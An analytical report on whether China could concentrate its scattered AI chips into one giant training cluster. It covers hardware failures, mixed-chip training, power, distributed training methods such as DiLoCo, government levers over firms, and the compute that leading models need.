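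In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each group of chips some of the other groups' data, so that the remaining groups can supply a failed group's share of the corrections. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with duplicating the work. However, it requires two or three times as much computation, which is a serious drawback for a country that wants to pool its chips because it has too few.

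Some faulty parts keep working, but more slowly. *MCCL* describes these "gray failures" as harder to detect than a crash, and one of them can delay every chip for thousands of steps. The chance that at least one chip is slow rises with the number of chips, so operators of a huge cluster need to measure performance constantly as well as keep spares.

New hardware can quickly become more reliable as engineers gain experience running it. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on clusters of up to 2,048 early-generation accelerators, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours between March and July, and the average time to resume fell from 2.5 hours to less than 10 minutes. Huawei's customers could make similar progress with the Ascend 950, but they would have to repeat the work each time they moved to a much larger scale, because different faults become common.

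### Mixing chips from different makers

Estimates of what China could pool include Ascends, smuggled Nvidia chips and H800s, so a planner might want to combine them in one training run. Engineers would then have to give the faster chips more work, and dividing the work is harder when the chips also differ in memory. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in which the chip with the highest peak speed ranked only third of four in actual training. It had 32 gigabytes of memory, so it spent much of its time moving data.

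Training across different chips also requires compatible number formats and closely matching results. Because the 910C lacks DeepSeek's 8-bit training format, a mixed run would have to convert between formats or use a slower one that all the chips can handle. Even in the same format, chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Tang and colleagues compared four chip types tested in China with Nvidia's A100 on a 20-billion-parameter model and found average differences of 0.4% to 1.2% in the training loss, a measure of the model's errors. They accepted anything below 1.5%, but their comparison lasted only 300 steps. Small differences could matter more in a run of many thousands.

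Software and networking add more work, because each maker has its own programming tools and communication library, and these libraries are generally incompatible. Tang and colleagues built a common software layer for both the tools and the libraries. They then divided the model's layers by chip type, putting early layers on chips with more memory and later ones on faster chips. This division keeps the most frequent data exchanges among identical chips.

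With this method, a mixed cluster with 256 chips of each of four types trained a 100-billion-parameter model at 104% of the combined speed of the four groups working separately. That required raising the data per step from 2 million to 8 million tokens; at 2 million, the cluster reached only 77%. It could exceed 100% because the chips' strengths complemented each other, but a million-chip run could not keep increasing the tokens per step in the same way. Dividing the work carefully also mattered, since splitting it uniformly in a separate test made each step take 26% longer.

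Other tests are smaller or involve more similar hardware. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, on models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters. *HETHUB* (2024) describes a cluster of 768 accelerators that combined AMD chips with an unnamed type. Even chips with the same name can differ in speed, memory and communication, so *ETH* (2026) treats three versions of the Ascend 910B as different devices.

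These experiments make a mixed cluster of a few thousand chips look practical. For a very large run, a planner would probably do better to use one chip type and leave the others for experiments, inference or preparing data. In April 2026, that would have limited the run to at most the 910Cs ChinaTalk counted, which were equivalent to 499,000 H100s and all already had owners.

### Power and construction

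Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, so similar chips totaling a million H100e would need about 2.1 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. A million H100e would need 3.7 gigawatts at the power per H100e that Epoch AI expects for Horinger's next building, which will hold Ascend 950s. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 gigawatts per million H100e. The difference comes mainly from the chips. Blablová and Rahman's data imply that a B200 does about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per unit of energy as a 910C.

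Cheap electricity could offset much of this. A site built with 910Cs would use about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same peak compute, so its power bill would be the same if its electricity cost 40% as much. Even without a discount, the extra electricity would be affordable. Including cooling, it would come to about 14 terawatt-hours a year for each million H100e, which would cost $0.7 billion a year at an assumed price of 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia servers and network equipment for a million H100e would cost around $22 billion.

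Delivering that much power to one place is harder than paying for it. Liao said Huawei chose roughly 200,000 chips partly because that was a conservative size for the power system of a single Chinese campus. At about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 Ascend 950s would use 360 megawatts. A million would need five times as much power and far more cooling. Huawei plans to spread the racks out, since floor space is cheap, and connect them with optical links that lose little speed over distance.

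Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is the most obvious candidate for such a site. Envision's Galaxy, DeepSeek's data centre and Vnet's campus there are planned to have about 2.5 gigawatts in total, though they have different owners. If Envision kept adding capacity to Galaxy at the pace it plans through the end of 2027, in about 2030 that campus alone would have the 2.1 gigawatts needed to run enough 910Cs to equal a million H100s. A government that made the site a priority could build it faster, but would then have to wait for the chips.

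## Whether distant data centres could train one model together

If Chinese firms linked their data centres with optical fibre, they could pool compute without moving any chips, and no single campus would need several gigawatts of power. But the sites would have to exchange results throughout training over distances of hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

### Delay and bandwidth

Distance affects an exchange in two ways. Delay is the time a signal takes to reach the other end. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so every 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds, whatever equipment the operator buys. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and operators can increase it by laying more fibre. Together they give the time for one exchange:

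exchange time ≈ distance ÷ speed of light in fibre + amount of data ÷ bandwidth

Ordinary training has to wait for both at every step because all copies of the model must apply the same update before they continue. Engineers can shorten the wait by overlapping some of it with calculation.

Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients, the corrections to those parameters, comes to 3.2 terabytes. Sending it one way over a link of one terabit per second takes about 26 seconds. The signal's travel time adds only 0.005 seconds.

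A step in Huawei's Pangu run took 17.2 seconds, so chips that waited for every exchange would be idle 60% of the time. Future steps could be shorter, which would increase the idle share. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 4.8 seconds for a much larger run, which would leave the chips idle 84% of the time. Adding sites would also increase the load on each link, which would have to carry 1.75 times as much data if eight data centres passed the corrections around a ring.

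Delay matters far more for exchanges within each copy of the model. A round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes 10 milliseconds, about 100,000 times as long as the round trip Liao gives for chips in one Huawei system. Engineers therefore usually give each site at least one full copy.

### How American companies link their sites

One remedy is more bandwidth. To keep each exchange below 5% of a 4.8-second step, the two sites in the example would need a link of about 107 terabits per second. Links this fast already exist over short distances. The networking company DriveNets (2026) says it has joined two clusters of Nvidia H200s 84 km apart at 111.2 terabits per second. That link could send the 3.2 terabytes in 0.23 seconds.

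Epoch AI modelled a far larger network, with 4,800 km of fibre linking 23 sites in the eastern United States for a 10-gigawatt run to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. A signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Each link would have to carry 6,000 terabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and exchanging data between sites would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The calculation assumes that each site already runs smoothly by itself.

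Google has trained leading models this way, but has not made clear how far apart the data centres were. According to SemiAnalysis, Google used several data centres to train its first Gemini Ultra model. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But the "job" may be a collection of separate tasks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network lets the company allocate pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the sites. Running separate tasks at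 different sites would require much less communication between them than splitting a single pre-training run.

Network companies expect more of these connections. Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link data centres in different regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, and Google intends to use its new Virgo network to treat a whole campus as one system.

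But American companies are still building giant campuses. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* takes this as a sign that splitting a run makes training substantially less efficient. Epoch AI gives other reasons: long links add points of failure, cables need permits from many authorities, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. It expects companies to split runs mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place.

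Limited power is a weaker reason to split a training run across data centres in China, where some transmission lines can carry more than 10 gigawatts. The main reason there would be that the chips are already scattered among many owners.

### Exchanging results less often

Sites can also manage with less bandwidth. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which works in rounds:

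1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model. The update also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than a plain average.

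If the two sites in the example merged their changes every 100 steps, they would train for 29 minutes between exchanges. A 26-second exchange would then add only 1.5% to the length of the run.

But the copies drift apart between merges, so the averaged model can be worse than one from ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo lost little quality with up to 500 steps between merges, but lost more as the number of sites grew. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

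Later methods reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them in turn while training continues. It also compresses each value to four bits, which brings the total reduction in bandwidth to about a hundredfold. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, at two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller.

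Decoupled DiLoCo also removes most of the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that merges changes from whichever groups of chips have sent them, while every group keeps training. A slow or broken group misses some merges and catches up later. The newest variant, *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), alternates between two versions of the model, so the sites can train one while they exchange changes to the other.

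| Test | Parameters | Groups of chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, quality | 9 billion | 8 | 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, against 67.8% and 56.2% for ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, distance | 12 billion | 8, across the United States | About as fast as the same method in one data centre |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20, over the internet | Better than Meta's Llama 2 70B on some tests and worse on others |
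| LACCO | Up to 0.5 billion | Up to 16 | Lower error than earlier methods that fully hide the exchanges |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions. Ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 times slower, but the researchers had not tried to reserve extra bandwidth for it, which a company planning such a run would do.

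Covenant-72B used even slower links: ordinary internet connections. Its participants, who could join or leave freely, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging model updates. The comparison with Llama 2 is rough because Meta released that model in 2023 and trained it on nearly twice as much text, and the two developers used different data and methods.

All these runs were far smaller than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for xAI's Grok 4, a model from mid-2025. Its 20 participants needed only about 160 B200s in total, or 400 H100e. The company 0G says its DiLoCoX framework can scale to 107 billion parameters, a fifteenth of the size of V4-Pro. The small scale partly reflects how few chips these projects had, so it does not prove that the methods would fail on a larger model.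 But a Chinese lab that used them to train its next flagship model would be taking a considerable risk.

Two other results from Douillard, Rush and colleagues would be useful to China, even at a single site. The first is that splitting chips into independent groups reduces the time lost to failures. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, about six times as often as the chips in Meta's Llama 3 run. The chips did useful work 88% of the time when split into eight groups, compared with 58% when run as one system, even though that system could keep training without its broken parts.

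The second result comes from a test that mixed two types of Google chip, one up to 18% slower than the other, and added further differences in speed. The groups of chips worked all the time, compared with 84% of the time when they had to wait for one another, and the finished model was about as good. A planner could use the same approach to train a model with Ascends at one site and Nvidia chips at another. The difference in speed would be much larger than in Google's test, although a site with slower chips could make up for it by using more of them.

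### Reinforcement learning tolerates distance better

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate a model's attempts at a task do not need to exchange data with one another. Each site receives a copy of the model and sends back text. At four bytes per token, a billion tokens of text take up 4 gigabytes, about 1/800 the size of one copy of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

Sending a new version of the model takes much more data, but the sites can keep generating attempts with an old version until the new one arrives. Developers often let the sites run two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI's 2025 article. The largest such run it describes is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

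At that ratio, Huawei's Horinger campus could update a model while chips elsewhere, totalling 324,000 H100e, generated the attempts. China's H20s would suit generating attempts, though a planner would probably leave them out of a large pre-training run.

The ratio varies with the task and the model, and the machines doing the updates still need fast links between them. Prime Intellect itself trained the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, on a single centralised system. Reinforcement learning can evidently be done across distant sites, but a company that can get enough chips in one place may still prefer to use them there.

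### What China has demonstrated

In December 2025 China opened the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). It links 40 cities with about 55,000 km of optical fibre. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the facility's pool of distant computing centres achieved 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, according to Gizmodo (2025).

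The best documented test was a file transfer. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) says CENI carried 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou province to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, and China Daily gives the same account. Tom's Hardware puts the distance at 1,000 km and describes CENI as an experimental research network.

The transfer rate works out to 100 gigabits per second, a tenth of the bandwidth in the worked example. At that rate, sending one set of corrections for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take more than four minutes, about 15 times as long as a step in the Pangu run. Ordinary training at 98% efficiency would need around 73 terabits per second, about 700 times the rate in the test. CENI may be able to carry more than it did in the test, but the transfer does not show that it can support this kind of training run.

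It is unclear what workload the 98% refers to. It could describe a smaller model, a faster link or a method that exchanges results less often. If two sites merged their changes only every 500 steps, they could train that model at 97% of full speed over a link of 100 gigabits per second. But a speed figure wouldn't reflect any loss of quality from merging so rarely. Liu's claim is plausible for some kinds of training, but it is weak evidence that China can pre-train a leading model across 40 cities.

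In September 2024, the American industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said that China had trained one generative AI model across several data centres, using different makes of chip. He gave few details and thought China was the first to do it, although Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several sites.

### What would still have to be in one place

China could probably pre-train a model across a few large sites if it connected them with dedicated fibre. The obvious place to start is Inner Mongolia, where Horinger and Vnet's campus in Ulanqab are less than 200 km apart and together have about 204,000 H100e. At the American prices in Epoch AI's analysis, 200 km of cable with the capacity of its hypothetical network would cost about $12 million, plus the switches at each end, which is very little compared with the cost of the chips. The two campuses would still have only 14% of Colossus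 2's compute.

Linking dozens of small centres looks much less attractive. China's 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each might hold about 400,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI's extrapolation for DiLoCo implies that a run across 52 sites would need about 2.2 times as much compute as a run at one site for the same result:

400,000 H100e ÷ 2.2 ≈ 180,000 H100e of useful compute

By the same rule, Horinger and Vnet's campus alone would provide about as much. Newer methods may reduce the loss, since Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training with eight groups. But its scores fell slightly in a smaller test with 16 groups, and 52 would be far more than either test used.

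The largest models could also be too big for small centres to hold. A centre with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs could hold several copies of V4-Pro, but a 40-trillion-parameter model could need about 28,000 chips per copy. Engineers could divide the layers of one copy among several centres, but the largest test of this approach that Epoch AI describes used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

In principle, low-communication methods would also let a run include chips in Malaysia. The delay between Johor and Inner Mongolia would matter little if the sites exchanged updates to the model only every half hour. China would need to keep its access to the rented chips, which the American rule on remote access puts in doubt.

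How many of the chips need to be in one place therefore depends on the stage of training. Data centres almost anywhere can generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning. Updating a model during reinforcement learning needs at least one good cluster, and pre-training a leading model would be safest on one campus or a few large ones close together. Linking sites would spare firms the cost of moving their servers, but they still couldn't use those chips for their own models and customers during the run.

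## Whether the government could make firms give up their chips

To fill one very large cluster, the Chinese government would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. It has used its strong powers over those companies to influence which chips firms buy and where data centres go, but there is no public report of it taking installed AI chips from a large private firm. Officials can redirect new chips more easily, because no service depends on them yet.

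### The government's levers

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, approves each purchase of Nvidia's H200, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that firms must state how many chips they want and why. The NDRC could therefore send all legally imported H200s to one project by refusing every other request.

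The government's main lever over Chinese chips is its influence over Huawei and SMIC, whose largest shareholders include state funds. Huawei already rations its output. James reports that, according to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and was allotted 16,000. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which published the transcript, identifies the chips as Ascend 950s and production capacity as the only serious bottleneck. Huxiu also warns that software transcribed the recording and may have got numbers wrong. DeepSeek later reportedly ordered 160,000 chips, exactly ten times the allotment, so one of the figures could be an error. There is no public evidence that officials set the allotment, but if the government did set allotments, it could decide which labs grew.

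State funding gives officials leverage over data centres as well as chips. AI data centres have received more than $100 billion of it since 2021, and most data centres in China have received some, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today. RAND also lists vouchers for subsidised compute and an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups.

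Cheap electricity is a weaker incentive, because power costs much less than chips. In Inner Mongolia it costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Free power might persuade a company to build in one province instead of another, but it would not make up for losing its chips.

The state can instruct the telecom carriers it owns. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data parks and that its AI data centres have a contracted scale of more than 7 gigawatts. At the density of Huawei's Horinger campus, 7 gigawatts would hold more than 3 million H100e, which would take Huawei over three years to make at its present output. The carriers could provide the site for a giant cluster much sooner than they could provide the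 chips.

China's constitution also lets the government requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian resources once the state has declared a mobilisation. Officials rarely need such formal powers. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. A state-backed fund also took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat. Large technology companies would be unlikely to refuse a direct order from China's leaders, though they could comply slowly or hand over their worst chips.

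Officials are also getting better information about where the chips are. In September 2026, the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power across the country. It reported a total of 2,185 exaflops for June, which equals about 1.1 million H100e if the ministry counts 8-bit operations or 2.2 million if it counts 16-bit ones. The larger figure is a little above ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. But owners of smuggled chips, which include some of the best in the country, have good reason not to report them.

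### What Beijing has done

The government has used these levers mainly to connect scattered data centres and to create a market for Chinese chips:

- **2021 and 2022:** The NDRC launched a national integrated computing network in 2021. In February 2022 the government approved eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters under "East Data, West Compute", a programme to move data processing to regions with cheap land and power.
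- **July 2025:** Reuters reported that the industry ministry and the three state carriers were preparing a platform to sell surplus computing power from underused data centres.
- **Summer 2025:** Officials discouraged technology companies from buying Nvidia's H20, citing security, after Washington had allowed sales to resume.
- **November 2025:** Reuters reported an order that new data centres with any state funding use only Chinese AI chips.
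- **April 2026:** China's leadership made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water and electricity.
- **June 2026:** Bloomberg reported the draft plan to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years.
- **July to November 2026:** Beijing let H200s into the mainland in small numbers.

The network's national platform now has more than 10,000 business users, over 200 service providers and more than 2,000 computing products, and officials are connecting it to platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research institute under the industry ministry, said policy had shifted from building facilities to making sure businesses can find and use them. The government is trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small firms. Reserving a large part of the country's compute for one project would conflict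 with these aims.

The 2026 plan would give the state far more compute of its own. *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, a Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review, says the money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The plan excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it is unclear how their data centres would fit into the network. If the Nvidia hardware for a million H100e costs $22 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, a third of the budget would buy about 4.5 million H100e, five times what Huawei is making this year. Chinese chips have different prices, but chip shortages would probably limit the plan long before money did.

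The Financial Times reported in 2025 that 15 companies were investing about $37 billion in data centres in Wuhu, in eastern China, and that the city would pay up to 30% of the cost of their AI chips. The sites would be cheap to link because they are close together, but they have different owners, who were building them mainly to serve users in Shanghai and other nearby cities.

The November 2025 order came closest to interfering with chips already in place. Data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials decided on more advanced projects case by case. At least one private company in the north-west had to put its project on hold. The order shows that Beijing can impose costs on firms for a national goal. But Reuters could not establish whether it applied nationwide, and there were no reports of officials giving the removed chips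 to anyone else.

### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

Beijing's handling of the H200 is the best evidence of its current priorities. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. They would amount to about 600,000 H100e, more than seven times Horinger's compute and 41% of Colossus 2's. If Beijing had put them in one data centre, China would have by far its largest known cluster, without taking chips from existing services.

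The stockpile may be smaller than Reuters' sources said. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At $20,000 each, that would pay for only about 120,000 H200s, though Nvidia could have sold the rest of the stockpile in earlier quarters or through intermediaries. Even 120,000 H200s would have about one and a half times Horinger's compute.

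Officials have instead let several companies import small batches of chips. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each in August, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, which cites the Financial Times. Each could buy up to 100,000, but officials told them to send most of their orders to Hong Kong, where neither has a data centre. The chips were for training models, and Beijing wanted firms to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

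Beijing evidently accepts a slower start for its AI labs in order to protect the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. It could reverse this policy quickly, since the chips are already at the border. American rules would complicate pooling them, because Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and required checks on the buyers. If a state project took the chips, the United States could end further sales. That threat matters less now that Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips, as The Straits Times reported in November in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

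### What the idle centres reveal

Local governments have a poor record of putting chips where developers need them. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS. The head of the National Data Administration urged local officials to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction, but many built anyway. Only about half of the Chinese-owned centres in Strider's 2025 count were operating. In July 2025, Reuters found more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023, and its sources estimated that centres were using 20% to 30% of their capacity.

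This record is consistent with RAND's criticism that China allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently. But RAND still expects state support to speed up China's AI development overall, and it credits private companies with most of the progress so far.

The building boom is only weak evidence that Beijing could not concentrate chips if it tried. The national programme deliberately spread its eight hubs across the country, partly to bring investment to poorer regions, and no known policy aimed to build one giant cluster. The boom does show that local officials will compete for data centres even when the central government tells them to slow down. A province that has borrowed to fill a computing centre would probably resist losing its chips, even if they were often idle.

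The government's control over private buyers is also incomplete, and firms that want Nvidia chips have found ways to get them despite official pressure to buy Chinese ones. Small quantities of H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Officials may have tolerated these purchases because the companies need the compute.

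### What each owner would lose

The holders of China's chips would have very different reasons to resist or support a national project.

| Holder | Main loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Compute for its own models and for ranking videos | Some influence over the project, as the largest private holder |
| Alibaba | Chips that it rents to cloud customers | A large buyer for T-Head's chips |
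| Tencent | Chips for Hunyuan, its own model | Access to more compute than it can buy |
| Huawei | Freedom to choose its customers | A guaranteed buyer and a showcase for its largest systems |
| State carriers | Capacity for existing customers | Funding and control of the site |
| Local governments | Chips in centres they have paid for | Major investment for the chosen region |
| Smaller labs | Independence, and possibly staff | Far more compute than they can afford |

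The big internet companies would be the hardest to satisfy. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, and much of the return depends on having chips to rent out. Moving its best chips to a state project would leave Alibaba paying for data centres it could not fill. Beijing could not take ByteDance's overseas chips, so the company could lose most of its best chips in China and still train models abroad, as long as American rules allowed it.

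Fair compensation would be expensive because the chips are scarce. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold for about $900,000 in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. At that price, replacing 500,000 H100e would cost about $56 billion, compared with $10 billion at $20,000 each. The government could afford $56 billion, but the owners would still have nowhere to buy that many replacements. They would probably value priority access to future Ascends more than cash.

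The carriers have the least to lose from giving up their chips. The national plan would expand their business from moving data to selling computing power, and China Mobile already aims to triple its AI compute by 2028 using Chinese chips, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. A project that began with the carriers' chips and new Ascends could grow for some time before it had to take chips from private firms.

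Smaller labs could gain a lot from a fairly small share of a national cluster. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to the leaked transcript. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* cites mainland media's calculation that training DeepSeek's planned two-trillion-parameter model would take the computing power of 30,000 H100s or H200s. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest the company would not give up. Its researchers choose their own projects for at least half their time and have no performance targets. If the state took over DeepSeek's research as well as its computing, some researchers might leave.

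### Precedents for concentrating scarce resources

Some Chinese scientists have asked for a national project. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a delegate to China's top political advisory body, argued in 2024 that competition among a hundred models had scattered the country's compute and delayed "sovereign-level" models. MERICS quotes Zhang calling for teams like those of "Two Bombs, One Satellite". In that programme, China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. China was poor at the time, and it succeeded by giving a few projects priority for scientists, factories and materials.

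The comparison supports the view that Beijing can direct a scarce resource to one goal for years. It works less well for AI chips because the state already owned the factories and institutes of the 1960s and could reassign their staff. Using the enriched uranium for a bomb didn't interrupt any service to paying customers, as pooling AI chips could. Success was also easy to recognise because a test showed whether a bomb worked, whereas officials could spend years deciding whether a large model justified its cost.

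The chip-making effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is more recent and involves private companies, but they mostly gain orders and funding from it. Pooling chips would require ByteDance and Alibaba to give their scarcest resource to a project that might help their rivals.

China has also tried milder forms of pooling for AI. Peng Cheng Lab, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, provided infrastructure that helped Huawei train its early PanGu models. It also leads a computing network that combines different kinds of chips. Beijing's city government set up a partnership in which it expected capable firms to share compute and technology with others. MERICS doubted that companies would put competition aside to do so. The leading labs were still training separately in late 2026, which suggests that invitations to share have done little to pool the most valuable chips.

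### American powers

The US government has less direct control over its technology companies than China's does. The Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to put government orders first, which could redirect new chips. Taking over a working data centre would be much harder to defend in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

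The United States also needs such powers less. *China's AI Policies*, a survey of rules up to May 2026, describes the American industry as concentrated and China's as more distributed, with the central government doing more to coordinate it. American labs already get very large clusters through ordinary contracts, as Anthropic did with SpaceX.

### Signs that consolidation had begun

A secret order to pool chips would be hard to hide for long, because it would change what companies could buy, build and release. Outsiders could look for several changes:

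- **Import approvals:** Officials release most of the H200s in Hong Kong to one buyer, instead of giving several companies about 10,000 each.
- **Huawei's deliveries:** One site gets most of the new Ascend 950DTs and 960DTs, while ByteDance, Tencent and other customers report unexplained delays.
- **Carrier projects:** China Mobile or China Telecom fills a gigawatt campus with a single type of training chip and does not offer the capacity to cloud customers.
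- **Cloud services:** Several companies raise prices or limit access at the same time, although the number of chips in the country is still growing.
- **Model releases:** Rival labs postpone their flagship models together, publish joint work or move senior researchers to a new organisation.
- **Construction:** Satellite images show cooling equipment going up at one campus much faster than at the other hubs, with new fibre routes to its neighbours.
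- **Official language:** Plans that now stress utilisation and affordable computing for small firms begin to name a single national model or training centre.

Delays and higher prices would be weak evidence on their own, since the American rule on remote access could cause both. Changes in who receives new chips would be stronger evidence, especially if officials gave one project the Hong Kong stockpile and most of Huawei's output in the same few months.

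## One very large training run or many experiments

If Beijing did gather most of the country's good chips at one site, the gain would depend on how much a larger training run improves a model and on what the chips could have done elsewhere. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Assuming 30% utilisation, which Huawei reached in its Pangu run, the 81,000 H100e at Horinger would do:

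81,000 × 990 trillion × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 operations a day

At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 48 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other clusters. The 900,000 H100e are what China might gather from its existing chips in the middle case. A site that received half of Huawei's output from 2027 onwards would have roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2028.

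| Cluster | H100e | Time for 10^26 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 7,600 | 17 months | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Meituan's 50,000 accelerators, if 910Cs | 38,000 | 103 days | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 48 days | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Pooled chips, middle case | 900,000 | 4 days | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Half of Huawei's output, 2027 and 2028 | 1,160,000 | 3 days | 2.7 × 10^27 |
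| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 3 days | 3.4 × 10^27 |

The larger figures are optimistic because failures and communication take up more time in a bigger cluster. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the figure for Colossus 2, but probably not for Horinger's 910Cs.

Pooling chips into one cluster would shorten a very large training run without adding to the national total of operations. Ten sites of 90,000 H100e would together do as many operations in 90 days as one site of 900,000. But one of the ten sites would need about two and a half years to train a model with 2.1 × 10^27 operations by itself, and better methods would probably have made the model obsolete by then.

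### How much compute the leading models needed

Recent leading models needed less compute than most outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal for common limits on AI development. Some of the models below 10^26 set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms but still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

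The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so Horinger could have done the arithmetic for most of the year's Claude models in under seven weeks each, and Meituan's cluster in 15 weeks. On this evidence, China does not need to pool its chips to train a model of that size.

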